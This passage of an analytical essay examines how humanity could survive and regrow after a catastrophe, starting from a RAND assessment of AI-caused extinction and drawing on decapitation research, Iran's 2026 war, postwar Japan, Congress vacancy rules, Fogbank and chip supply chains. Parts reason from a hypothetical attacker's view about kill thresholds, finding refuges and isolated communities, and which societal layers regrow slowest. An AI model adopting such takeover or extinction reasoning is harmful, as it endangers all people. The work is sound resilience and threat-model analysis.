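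RAND assessed the three threats separately, so it probably overstates how hard extinction would be for a determined attacker. It acknowledges that such an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, also finds a combination of causes more plausible than a pandemic or nuclear war alone. RAND says little about attackers with other aims, and the Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that taking control does not require killing everyone.

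Experts disagree widely about the individual threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one pair of researchers who judged extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. The historical record offers only limited guidance about a disease designed to leave no survivors. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Epidemics that followed European colonization killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but the survivors' descendants still live there.

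### How many survivors are enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a good chance of lasting for many generations. Smaller groups risk inbreeding, and a bad harvest or a few years with too few births can wipe them out. Vermeer puts the minimum for reviving the human species at a few thousand people. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, hundreds of times that minimum.

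To leave only 3,000 people, an attacker would have to kill about 99.99996% of humanity. That would require extraordinary thoroughness, but much less than killing everyone. The earlier calculation left an average of eight survivors. An attacker that needed everyone dead would have failed, but eight people could not restore the species even if they found each other. A submarine fleet is different because a single surviving submarine can do what the attacker most fears.

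The total number of survivors can also be misleading. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors. Only about one in 20 villages of 500 people would have any, usually just one. Most survivors would be in or near cities, where there might be plenty of stored food at first but few people who knew how to grow more. Whether they could rebuild would depend on how many found each other before the food ran out.

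An isolated community that escapes intact is a much better source of regrowth than scattered survivors. Its members already know each other, include children and adults of different ages, and may produce their own food. A thousand such people could easily contribute more to the species' recovery than ten thousand scattered ones. An attacker would therefore have good reason to focus on these communities, which are often easy to find on a map. Their main protection is that the attacker must reach each one separately, at a time when it may have lost much of its own infrastructure.

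### Refuges as hidden regrowth sources

Proposed refuges would create such communities deliberately. A refuge might be a bunker, a remote island or a submarine, with enough people, supplies and instructions to start again after a catastrophe. It only has to be well protected and well stocked to survive a natural disaster, but it also has to stay hidden to survive an attacker that strikes everything at once.

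If the attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each refuge, 22 refuges give a 90% chance that at least one escapes. If it has a 99% chance of finding each, the same chance of a survivor requires 230. But the chances of finding each refuge are unlikely to be independent. One ministry may keep a list of them all, one company may supply their air filters, and satellites may photograph the construction of every entrance. Several groups building secretly and separately would be safer than one large programme with the same number of sites.

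Size and secrecy also conflict. A single bunker for 3,000 people would meet Vermeer's minimum but would be hard to build unnoticed. Smaller refuges are easier to hide, but their occupants would have to find each other later to form a viable population. A missile submarine is about as well hidden as any inhabited place can be, but it carries only around 150 people, so reaching 3,000 would take about 20 crews. Their food would also last for months rather than years.

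A refuge also needs people inside when the attack comes. If the occupants live elsewhere and plan to enter after a warning, an attack without warning leaves the refuge empty. Permanent occupants avoid this problem, but someone has to recruit and supply them, and each delivery may reveal the site. Eventually the occupants have to come out to farm and look for other survivors, and an attacker that is still active is most likely to find them then.

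## What the killing of leaders shows about replacement

Decapitation is the killing or removal of an organization's leaders to disable it. Warden ranked leaders first among the targets in his five-ring scheme. Governments have tried decapitation on hundreds of armed groups and a few states, so there is more evidence about how organizations replace leaders than about how they replace most other things.

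Redundancy and regenerative capacity are harder to tell apart in people than in machines. A deputy can replace a killed leader the same day but may need a year to win the members' obedience, and may then run the organization quite differently.

### Terrorist groups that lost a leader

Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries between 1970 and 2008. Nearly all had carried out at least four attacks, one or more of them fatal. Price counted a group as having ended after two years without an attack.

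States killed or captured the top leader of 131 of these groups at least once, and 93 of those (71%) ended. Of the 76 groups that never lost a leader this way, 44 (58%) ended. This comparison probably understates the effect, because a group that lasts longer has more time to lose a leader. Price therefore used survival models, which medical researchers use to estimate how a treatment changes the risk of death at each age. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as the others, depending on how long Price assumed the effect lasts.

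Only 40 of the 131 groups (31%) ended within two years of losing a leader. That is still more than one would expect by chance, since the average group lasted about 16 years, which implies very roughly a 12% chance of ending in any two-year period.

A group that lost its leader in its first year was nearly nine times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect was about half as large for groups ten years old, and Price thinks it may disappear after about twenty years. The formula in the paper still gives about double the normal risk at twenty years, so "may disappear" presumably means that the effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Older groups have usually had more practice at replacing people.

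Groups were also more likely to end after losing leaders in other ways. In the year of the change, a group was 7.2 times as likely to end if the state had killed or captured its leader, 5.8 times if the members had thrown the leader out, and 4.7 times if the leader had resigned. The differences between these figures are not statistically reliable. Some of the risk probably existed before the change, since a failing group is more likely to expel its leader. But groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents also faced about 2.5 times the usual risk, although this estimate rests on few cases. Terrorist groups seem to be bad at succession whatever the cause. Price attributes this partly to secrecy, which discourages groups from writing down how they work, and partly to followers' attachment to a particular leader.

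### Attempts that narrowly failed

These figures could mislead if governments mostly catch the leaders of groups that are already losing. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, dealt with this by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. For example, Russian agents reportedly hid explosives in a car due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his itinerary changed and he rode with another driver.

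In a sample of 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, Johnston found 118 attempts on the top leaders of insurgencies, 46 of which succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large compared with the average year, when about 9% of campaigns ended and the government won about 5%.

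The comparison is fair only if the successes and failures happened in similar wars. Johnston checked the countries' wealth, type of government, population, army size and terrain. Only population differed noticeably. A further test compared successful and failed attempts with similar years without an attempt. Failed attempts made little difference, so the gap did not come from failures that had angered people and strengthened the insurgents.

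A campaign that ends within the year gives the insurgents little time to find a new leader. Johnston's example is the JVP, a communist movement in Sri Lanka that relied heavily on Rohana Wijeweera. In both the 1971 uprising and the one that began in 1987, the authorities captured Wijeweera, his subordinate commanders could not carry out the operations he had planned, and the army soon defeated them. Between the uprisings, the movement got its old leader back instead of producing a new one, which is closer to repair than to regeneration.

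### Why Jordan disagrees

The political scientist Jenna Jordan has long argued that decapitation usually fails. *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) explained this with a theory of organizational resilience and predicted that Osama bin Laden's death would not cause al-Qaeda to decline much. Jordan's book *Leadership Decapitation* (2019) examines 1,276 cases and finds that groups that lost leaders were no more likely to end than other groups. The most active groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader.

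The three studies differ in whom they count as a leader and what they count as success.

| | Price | Johnston | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | Terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Insurgencies, 1975–2003 | Terrorist groups, 1970–2016 |
| Leaders | Top leaders only | Top leaders only | Top leaders and others in senior positions |
| Comparison | Groups that had not lost a leader | Years in which an attempt failed | Groups that had not lost a leader |
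| Outcome | Whether the group ended, then or later | Whether the war ended that year, and who won | Whether the group ended, and how often it attacked |
| Result | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end | 27 points more likely to end | No significant effect on survival |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which leaders each study counted. Price recorded 204 killings and captures of top leaders, an average of fewer than two for each group that lost one. Jordan's 1,276 cases include many people below the top, whom a group can usually replace by promoting someone. Her own results support this explanation, since removing the top leader reduced terrorist activity more than removing people in the next tier, according to Miller's (2023) review of *Leadership Decapitation*. Groups that survive also add more cases to the data. Hamas alone survived 81 attempts on its leadership, while a group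 that collapses after its first loss can add only one case.

Jordan had already reviewed the other two studies in *Article Review 15* (2012), which objects that if a group ends ten years after its leader's death, something else may have ended it. This is a fair point about the groups that lasted longer, but Price also found a higher risk when he assumed that the effect lasted only one or two years. It is harder to answer Jordan's objection that Johnston's data stop in 2003, before many of the killings that failed to destroy their targets' organizations.

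How the organizations are defined also matters, though the direction of the effect is unclear. In Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, a roundtable on Jordan's book, Megan Stewart argues that the traits Jordan associates with resilience are really those of insurgencies. If she is right, insurgencies should survive the loss of a leader especially well, but Johnston studied insurgencies and found them vulnerable.

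The data on attacks are also poor. Jordan's source lists five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006. Craig Whiteside, another contributor to the roundtable, has collected 1,104 statements the group released that year, over 90% of them claiming at least one attack. Groups exaggerate, but not usually enough to explain a two-hundredfold difference. The error affects Jordan's findings about activity more than those about survival, since nobody doubts that the group survived.

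### Rules for choosing the next leader

Jordan attributes resilience mainly to bureaucracy and popular support, which help with different parts of replacement. A bureaucratic group has deputies who know the work and rules for who takes over. A popular one can get recruits, money and places to hide. A group with deputies but no recruits has fewer people to promote after each loss, and one with recruits but no rules may split over who should lead.

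Johnston and Jordan disagree about the case of Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path insurgency in Peru. Johnston writes that the police crippled the group's bid for power by capturing Guzmán in 1992. Miller reports that Jordan blames weak organization and the loss of local support. Both could be right, because a group that has alienated the villages it recruits from may carry on while its founder is free but be unable to replace him once he is captured.

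Price and Jordan disagree more sharply about ideology. Price found that religious groups normally outlast nationalist ones but are nearly five times as likely to end if they lose a leader, because the leader interprets the cause for the followers. Jordan thinks religious groups are especially resilient because their beliefs are already widespread in the community and do not need one person to explain them. This probably varies by group, since a sect that believes its founder is a prophet has more trouble replacing its leader than one whose members rely on a shared text.

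After bin Laden was killed in 2011, al-Qaeda took a month and a half to announce a successor, even though his longtime deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was ready to replace him. Price found the delay odd for an organization that knew its leader was the most wanted man in the world. Zawahiri was also said to lack bin Laden's charisma. Al-Qaeda still kept gaining affiliates, many of which ran their own operations and did not need a charismatic leader in Pakistan.

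The movement that became Islamic State learned to replace its leaders. An American air strike killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006. According to Whiteside, in Tankel's roundtable, the group replaced him with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat and drew up a standard procedure for choosing leaders. A candidate needed religious training, long service and descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. The next leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, met the same requirements. After American forces killed Baghdadi in 2019, the group announced a successor under an assumed name, and none of its foreign branches broke away.

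Islamic State chose leaders using a job description rather than a list of successors, so it could keep replacing them as long as qualified people remained. Its leaders also no longer needed to be famous commanders, because their authority came from the office. Whiteside thinks killing Zarqawi may have helped the group by removing a controversial foreigner and prompting these reforms.

### Iran in June 2025

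Iran offers an unusual comparison because Israel tried to kill the leaders of its armed forces twice in eight months. In June 2025, Israel set out to kill key commanders within the first 48 hours of a twelve-day war. Carvalho and Rego (2026) report in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* that Iran then launched twelve waves of missiles and drones, including 370 to 550 ballistic missiles, but that its fire became less coordinated and less effective as the war went on.

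Carvalho and Rego think the deaths of commanders at several levels contributed to this. The surprise attack left posts empty. Early assessments instead credited the destruction of launchers, radars and supply sites, an explanation Carvalho and Rego accept as plausible.

The timing gives some support to the early assessments. Iran's fire was at its best in the first days. If the loss of commanders had been the main problem, the worst disorder should have come then, with some improvement as replacements settled in. A steady loss of launchers would explain the decline, but so would inadequate replacements or a steady loss of commanders.

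### Iran from February to August 2026

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran together. They killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who had the final say in all matters of state, and many senior commanders. One was Mohammad Pakpour, the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Pakpour had taken over only in June 2025, after Israel killed his predecessor.

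This time Iran kept firing at Israel, American bases and energy plants across the Persian Gulf. Its forces were using a plan called mosaic defence, which General Mohammad Ali Jafari introduced in 2005. The IRGC later reorganized itself into 31 provincial commands, a change that *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Toprani and Prochnicki, 2026) dates to 2008. Each command has its own intelligence, supplies and chain of command, and its officers are authorized in advance to act in certain emergencies. The planners wanted to avoid the fate of Saddam Hussein's army in 2003, which collapsed along with its central command.

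RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* quotes Foreign Minister Abbas Araqchi as saying on 1 March that the system's units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions they had received earlier.

Iran had also reportedly named successors for its commanders as far as three ranks down. Suppose each of the 31 provinces has a commander and three successors, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of killing each person. On average, the attacker would kill all four in only about two provinces. But a single bomb could kill all four if they met in one room.

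Iran replaced different things at very different speeds.

| What Iran lost | How it managed | How long that took |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from Tehran | Provincial units followed earlier instructions | No delay |
| Its supreme leader | The Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba | About a month at most |
| Six senior military commanders | Mojtaba Khamenei made formal appointments | Up to 162 days |

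The first row shows adaptation, because the provinces managed for a while without a supreme leader. This can last only while the earlier instructions still fit the situation.

The Assembly of Experts chooses Iran's supreme leader, so it was the country's main means of replacing him. It made its choice in March. In *The Militant Republic of Iran*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Sleiman (2026) writes that several powerful men reportedly pressed members to pick Mojtaba, in some cases threatening them and their families.

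The military posts took longer to fill. *Who's who* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, dates the appointments to 9 August, four months after the ceasefire of 8 April. Xinhua's *Iran's supreme leader appoints 6 new military commanders* (2026) lists the six appointees. Ali Abdollahi became chief of staff of the armed forces, with Kioumars Heydari as his deputy. Ahmad Vahidi took command of the IRGC, with Mostafa Izadi as his deputy. Ali Azmaei took over the IRGC's navy, and Hossein Taeb took over its volunteer militia, the Basij.

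The jobs probably went undone for less time than the delay suggests. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran fills senior military posts left vacant after Israeli-US strikes* reports that Vahidi was "formally named" head of the IRGC, wording that suggests he may already have been doing the job. Some of the six vacancies may also date from later in the war.

The new leadership differs from the old. Sleiman describes six men at the centre of Iranian decision-making: Vahidi, Taeb, Abdollahi, Jafari, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf and Mohsen Rezaei. She judges them at least as aggressive and uncompromising as the men they replaced. Some of them had helped install the new supreme leader. Iran filled these positions without having to train anyone from scratch, because it could draw on veterans such as Jafari, a former head of the IRGC who had introduced the mosaic defence twenty years earlier.

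### Other explanations for Iran's survival

The comparison between the two wars is less clean than it looks, because several things changed besides the use of mosaic defence.

Iran had warning in 2026, whereas the June 2025 attack had been unexpected. Carvalho and Rego point out that a large American build-up in the region gave Iran time to coordinate its response and plan for several contingencies. The 2025 war had also shown Iran what an attempt to kill its commanders would look like. Warning alone could explain much of the improvement, even if the command structure had not changed.

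It is also uncertain how much the provinces acted on their own. Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst quoted by RFE/RL, took the continued barrages as a sign that central command was still working. Carvalho and Rego describe coordinated fire on several fronts, which 31 isolated commands would find difficult. But Turkey intercepted an Iranian missile near its border on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones at an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Such incidents would be expected if local units were choosing targets without checking with Tehran, though a navigation error could also cause them.

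Decentralization also has drawbacks. Colin Clarke, a terrorism researcher, told RFE/RL that scattered units would be harder to find and finish off but would have less impact because they could not concentrate their force. He expected experienced units to keep fighting and others to fall into confusion. The design was also meant mainly to resist a land invasion, with local units ambushing supply lines, but no invasion came.

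The regime may have survived because its elites were committed to it. Toprani and Prochnicki argue that no powerful institution in Iran would have gained from the regime's collapse, because the IRGC and the Basij depend on it for their survival. But this commitment can't easily explain why Iran fought better in 2026 than in 2025, since the elites had the same interests in both wars.

The attackers also stopped after 39 days, when the two sides reached a ceasefire, although President Trump had demanded unconditional surrender. RFE/RL reports that the United States and Israel were hitting mid-ranking provincial commanders and missile stocks as well as the top leadership, and Bruchmann doubted that Iran could replace its missiles after strikes on the factories. In a longer campaign, Iran might have run out of missiles well before it ran out of officers, leaving its commands in place with few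 missiles to fire.

### Germany in 1945

Toprani and Prochnicki propose three variables that decide whether killing a leader can bring down a regime:

- how far authority is concentrated in the leader
- whether the people who control the army, police and administration have their own reasons to keep the regime going
- whether it has a tested way of transferring power

They add that war can weaken a regime on all three, and that someone has to exploit the disruption. The plotters who failed to kill Hitler in July 1944 had planned for this, with army units ready to disarm the SS and a new government waiting to take over.

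The Soviet Union shows that a dictatorship can survive the loss of a dominant leader without preserving his policies. When Stalin died in 1953, the Communist Party and security services kept the country running while his colleagues shared power, and Nikita Khrushchev eventually won the leadership. Within three years Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, reversed major policies and released prisoners. Democratic Athens also changed course after Pericles died of plague in 429 BC. The Athenians chose the more aggressive Cleon, and Pericles' cautious strategy against Sparta did not last.

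Germany is the opposite case. The army, the SS and the party bosses all drew their power from access to Hitler, many officers had lost faith by 1944, and nobody had tested the succession. After Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, officials who had been executing people for trying to surrender gave up, fled or killed themselves, and no guerrilla resistance followed.

Hitler's will named Admiral Karl Dönitz as his successor. Dönitz took office almost at once and used his position to end the war. Filling the post quickly did not help the regime, because the new leader did not want to continue the war and few people would have followed him if he had. But Germany still needed someone who could authorize a surrender, and Dönitz did that. Success at replacement therefore depends on what the organization needs a leader for.

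It is hard to know how much of the collapse Hitler's death caused. By then the Allies had overrun most of Germany, and Soviet troops were fighting in the centre of Berlin. Toprani and Prochnicki acknowledge that Germany is an extreme outlier and their only clear example. They also say a planner can assess the three variables in advance. Iran casts some doubt on this, since by their own account the regime proved more robust than people assumed when the war began.

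### How few possible leaders the attackers killed

The United States killed or captured more than 287 senior al-Qaeda members between 1995 and 2016, according to Jordan's summary in The Cipher Brief of her research. That is about thirteen a year, so al-Qaeda could replace them by promoting just over one person a month. Both Price and Johnston counted only top leaders, and a typical group in Price's data lost one or two of them in its whole existence.

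The strikes on Iran were far more concentrated but still reached only a small share of the people who could lead. RFE/RL estimates that the IRGC has around 150,000 troops and the Basij about a million members. If the attackers had killed 1,500 members of the IRGC, 99% of the force would have remained. Iran also kept the towns that supply its recruits, the retired generals who came back to power, and the Assembly that chose its new leader.

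Evidence of this kind is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker also kills the deputies, the veterans and the likely recruits. It can't simply be scaled up, because an organization that easily promotes one person a month may fail completely if it has to replace half its members in a day. The Allied occupation of Germany went further than the other campaigns, since foreign armies held the whole country and stayed. But they left most Germans alive, and in 1949 West Germans elected a new parliament.

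## Which kind of resilience humanity mostly has

Postwar Germany had lost its leaders but still had its voters, towns and engineers. A society has several such layers, and an attacker can destroy one without destroying the rest. The layers also recover at very different speeds. A village can replace its mayor in an afternoon, while a country that loses its only maker of a machine part may go without that part for ten years.

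In an attack on humanity as a whole, the layers that matter most are people, local cooperation, governments, skilled knowledge and advanced industry.

### People and their neighbours

The world's 8.3 billion people live in almost every climate. They are partly independent, because a war or famine in one region need not harm people in another, but they can catch many of the same diseases and share one atmosphere. Any community large enough to be viable, perhaps a few thousand people, could regrow the human population.

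Regrowth is slow, however. The world's population doubled from three to six billion between 1960 and 1999, probably faster than ever before. If a catastrophe left 1% of today's population, the survivors would need about 260 years to restore the original number at that pace. They would be out of danger of extinction long before then.

Cooperation between neighbours comes back much faster. The attacks on New York on 11 September 2001 stranded hundreds of thousands of people in lower Manhattan, with the bridges, tunnels and subway closed. Ferries and tugboats began picking people up, the Coast Guard radioed for every available boat, and about 150 vessels carried around half a million people off the island in nine hours. Nobody had planned an evacuation on that scale, but the crews already had boats and knew the harbour, so they only had to organize themselves.

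The world has millions of villages, neighbourhoods, congregations and workplaces that could do something similar. A group whose members share a language and some trust can usually start working together within hours or days. The groups are not completely independent, because fear of infection or of strangers can spread through thousands of them at once. Neighbours can dig people out of a collapsed building, but they can't make antibiotics or run a national power grid.

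### Bombed cities in Japan

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, mostly in its last five months. They destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities, 2.2 million in all, and killed about 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Davis and Weinstein asked whether the damage permanently changed the cities' sizes.

Davis and Weinstein used population figures for 303 cities, bombed and unbombed, from 1925 to 1965. The worst-hit cities should have grown fastest after the war if cities made up their wartime losses, and no faster than the others if they didn't. Davis and Weinstein therefore measured how much of each city's wartime loss reappeared as extra growth between 1947 and 1960. They counted only the part of the loss that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain, so that ordinary growth or decline would not distort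 the result.

The answer was about 105%, which means the typical city completely recovered its relative size within 15 years of the war. Cities that had been growing quickly before the war tended to keep doing so. After allowing for this, the figure was 76% by 1960 and 103% by 1965.

The atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's residents, but the city still returned to its earlier growth trend, though it took a little longer than other cities. Its destroyed centre regained its old place in the city within five years, according to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*. In a follow-up study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even the same industries as before.

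Regrowth came mainly from the people who had survived. In the 144 cities with any casualties, an average of about 1% of residents died. Populations fell mostly because people moved away after their homes burned, and many of them could come back. About 80% of the 303 cities, with 37% of the urban population, were virtually untouched. Hiroshima's outskirts also survived. Reconstruction money for particular cities added less than one percentage point to the growth of the most heavily damaged ones, which grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960. That estimate excludes the food aid and industrial subsidies that went to the country as a whole.

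The study measures each city's share of the national population, so it can't show how fast Japan itself recovered. If the bombers had damaged every city equally, the shares would have stayed the same and the test would have detected nothing. City averages can also hide lasting damage to particular neighbourhoods. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a paper on the firebombing of Tokyo, reports modest social and economic inequalities that persisted for decades.

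### Refilling the US Congress

A country can take days or months to replace its officials, depending on the rules it has chosen. The two chambers of the US Congress, for example, have different rules for replacing members.

Lindsey Graham, a senator from South Carolina, died on 11 July 2026. The state's governor appointed Graham's sister Darline to the seat two days later, and she took office on 14 July (Ballotpedia, *U.S. Sen. Darline Graham takes office*, 2026). Governors can fill Senate vacancies by appointment in 45 states (USAFacts, *A senator's sister just filled his seat. How does that work?*, 2026). In the other five, the seat stays empty until an election.

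The Constitution has no such provision for the House of Representatives, so when a member dies, the seat stays empty until voters choose someone else. From 2013 to the start of 2025, the average vacancy lasted seven days in the Senate and 138 days in the House.

If an attack killed all 100 senators, governors could refill 90 of the seats within days. To prevent this, the attacker would also have to kill 45 governors in 45 state capitals, and then their successors. In Iran, by contrast, a single assembly chooses the supreme leader. The House draws its replacements from the most dispersed source, voters in 435 districts, but an election takes much longer than an appointment.

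After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress tried to shorten the delay in filling vacant House seats. Under a 2005 law, if the Speaker announces that more than 100 seats are vacant, the affected states must hold special elections within 49 days, unless an election for the seat is already due within 75 days. If the parties nominate the candidates, they have ten days to do so.

States may not be able to meet this 49-day deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Vacancies* (2024) lists eleven ordinary special elections in the previous two years. They took place an average of 120 days after the vacancy, and the fastest took 67. The Government Accountability Office surveyed election officials in all 50 states for *Elections* (2024). Of the 33 who replied, 19 had not known that the law existed, and 21 expected trouble preparing and printing ballots in time. Few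 companies make the special paper used for ballots, so states that could each manage an election on their own might fail if they all ordered paper in the same week.

Another law requires states to send ballots to soldiers and citizens overseas at least 45 days before a federal election. To obey both laws, a state would have to send those ballots within four days of the Speaker's announcement, but the parties have ten days to name their candidates. One official told GAO that holding the election within 49 days would be possible only if that deadline overrode the 45-day rule.

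Meanwhile, the surviving members could carry on under a House rule that allows a smaller quorum after a disaster. Brian Baird, a former congressman who has worked on the problem since 2001, considers the rule unconstitutional, and describes its effect as "whoever survives, that's the House" in Roll Call's *What happens if we do die?* (2026). In 2003 and again in 2022, a nonpartisan commission proposed a constitutional amendment to allow temporary appointments, but Congress has not adopted it. With the amendment, the House could refill almost as fast as the Senate, but many of its members would be unelected for a while.

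### Removing three layers of managers in Iraq

A country that replaces its legislature still needs people to run the ministries. In 2003 the American-led occupation of Iraq removed several layers of administrators at once under a policy called de-Baathification, named for Saddam Hussein's Baath Party.

The first order of the occupation authority in Iraq, on 16 May 2003, dismissed from public employment everyone who had held one of the Baath Party's four senior ranks. It also removed full party members of any rank from the top three layers of management in every ministry, state company, university and hospital. A second order a week later dissolved the army and the defence ministry. Tens of thousands of civilians, many of them teachers, and several hundred thousand soldiers lost their jobs.

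When an official dies, a deputy can usually take over. Here the deputies and the people below them were often party members too, since membership had helped people win promotion. This was a much harder test of replacement than al-Qaeda's loss of about one senior member a month.

Nearly all the dismissed officials were alive and still knew how to do their jobs. The source of regrowth was therefore intact, but a rule kept ministries from using it. The authorities later reinstated some officials, and a 2008 law allowed many lower-ranking Baath Party members to return. Iraq elected an assembly in January 2005, less than two years after the invasion, but many ministries continued to work badly for years.

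It is hard to know how much of this the dismissals caused, because looters had already stripped many ministry buildings in April 2003, the economy had suffered years of sanctions, and insurgents were soon killing officials. But the order shows that counting the people able to do a job can overstate how quickly a country will replace its officials.

### German scientists and their buildings

German universities lost both people and buildings between 1933 and 1945. In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists. Some departments lost nobody, while the mathematics department at Göttingen, one of the best in the world, lost more than half its members. In the 1940s, Allied bombing destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others.

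*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two shocks to compare the value of scientists with that of their facilities. It followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980 and compared those that lost more with those that lost less. This comparison works because neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended much on how well a department was doing.

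| Loss to a department | Immediate fall in scientific output | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Still visible in 1980 |
| 10% of its buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | None |

Losing scientists did four times as much immediate harm to the departments' output as losing the same share of facilities, and the harm was still visible almost fifty years later. Losing star scientists did the most damage. Waldinger attributes this to their role in attracting other successful scientists, so a department that lost its best people also became worse at replacing them.

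Physics Today's *German Science* (1951) similarly reports that Germany never successfully replaced the outstanding scientists who had died or emigrated, and adds that wartime isolation slowed recovery. Isolation affected the whole country, though, so it can't easily explain why some German departments did worse than others.

The Nazi dismissals of scientists did much less damage to humanity than to Germany. Many of the scientists went to Britain or the United States and kept working, so physics retained most of the knowledge that Göttingen and Berlin had lost. If an attacker killed scientists everywhere, the survivors would have no working department to move to.

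### Relearning how to make Fogbank

A skill can also be lost without an attack, as the people who have it gradually leave. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until the last W76 was finished in 1989, and the government later dismantled the plant.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, decided to make Fogbank again so that it could refurbish the W76 warhead. By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone with experience making the material had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The agency still had a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

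The NNSA wanted a new factory running by March 2005, which would have left two years for practice. The factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 its final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve the problem in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep the idle warhead assembly plant ready.

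According to a Los Alamos laboratory article summarized in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but the new material had too little of an impurity that was present in the old material and that the warhead needed. Perhaps nobody had written down that the impurity mattered because nobody had known it did.

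The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blames the closure of the factory and says that retirements made rebuilding harder. Forgetting the recipe and losing the staff are more alike than they sound, because a recipe that trained staff can't follow successfully is only part of the knowledge. The rest had been in the heads and habits of the people who left.

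Getting from the decision to a working process took about eight years, even with national laboratories, plenty of money and no interference. The NNSA had already learned from an earlier warhead programme that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Still, Fogbank is an extreme case, because secrecy meant that very few people understood it. Welding and midwifery are much harder to lose, since many thousands of people in every large country practise them daily and teach them.

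### A few makers of advanced chips

Most advanced industries depend on skills as specialized as those needed to make Fogbank, and on equipment that takes years to replace. Computer chips are the clearest example. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processor chips, and Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. Taiwan's share is lower if somewhat less advanced chips are included. A 2024 American industry report put 69% of the world's 2022 capacity for processor chips with features smaller than ten nanometres in Taiwan, and 31% in South Korea. TSMC has since started production in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan.

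Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. The machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Ordinary lenses absorb this light, so the machines need extremely smooth mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss makes. ASML sold 44 of the machines in 2024. Chinese engineers are trying to develop their own.

A supply chain like this is the opposite of a redundant system, because it needs every part. Suppose a machine depends on 100 companies, none of which has a competitor, and each has a 99% chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all 100 survive is only about 37%. If several are lost, production has to wait for the slowest to recover.

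TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. This took four and a half years even though the company had lost nothing, could send experienced engineers and could order machines from ASML. If ASML had to start again, the delay would probably be much longer. Engineers began working on extreme ultraviolet printing decades before chip factories started using it at scale in 2019. Survivors who knew that the method worked, and had old machines to study, could avoid many of the original mistakes, but nobody knows how much time this would save.

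The loss would take a while to cause serious harm. Existing chips last for years, and so do the hundreds of machines ASML has already sold, as long as someone can service them. Dozens of companies around the world also make older kinds of chip, which are good enough for cars, radios and many weapons.

### The layers compared

The regrowth times in the table below apply only if nobody interferes. The times for skilled knowledge and industry are rough estimates from the few cases available.

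| Layer | Working copies | Independence | Regrowth source | Regrowth time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 billion | High, except against disease or a change of climate | Any community of a few thousand | Centuries to regain full numbers |
| Local cooperation | Millions of groups | High, though mistrust can spread | Any group with a common language and some trust | Hours to weeks |
| Governments | Nearly 200 national ones and many thousands of local ones | Moderate | Voters, surviving officials and rules that people accept | Days for an appointment, months for an election, years for a ministry |
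| Skilled knowledge | From millions of people to a few dozen, depending on the skill | Often low for rare skills, whose holders may all work at one site | Practitioners, or students with good records | Years to decades |
| Advanced industry | One to three makers at the critical steps | Low, because competitors share suppliers | Engineers, surviving suppliers and old machines | About five years for one factory, perhaps decades for a whole supply chain |

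There are a great many people and local groups, and they can recover from a few survivors. Governments and common skills are in between. Advanced industry has hardly any spares and regrows slowly, so it has little of either kind of resilience.

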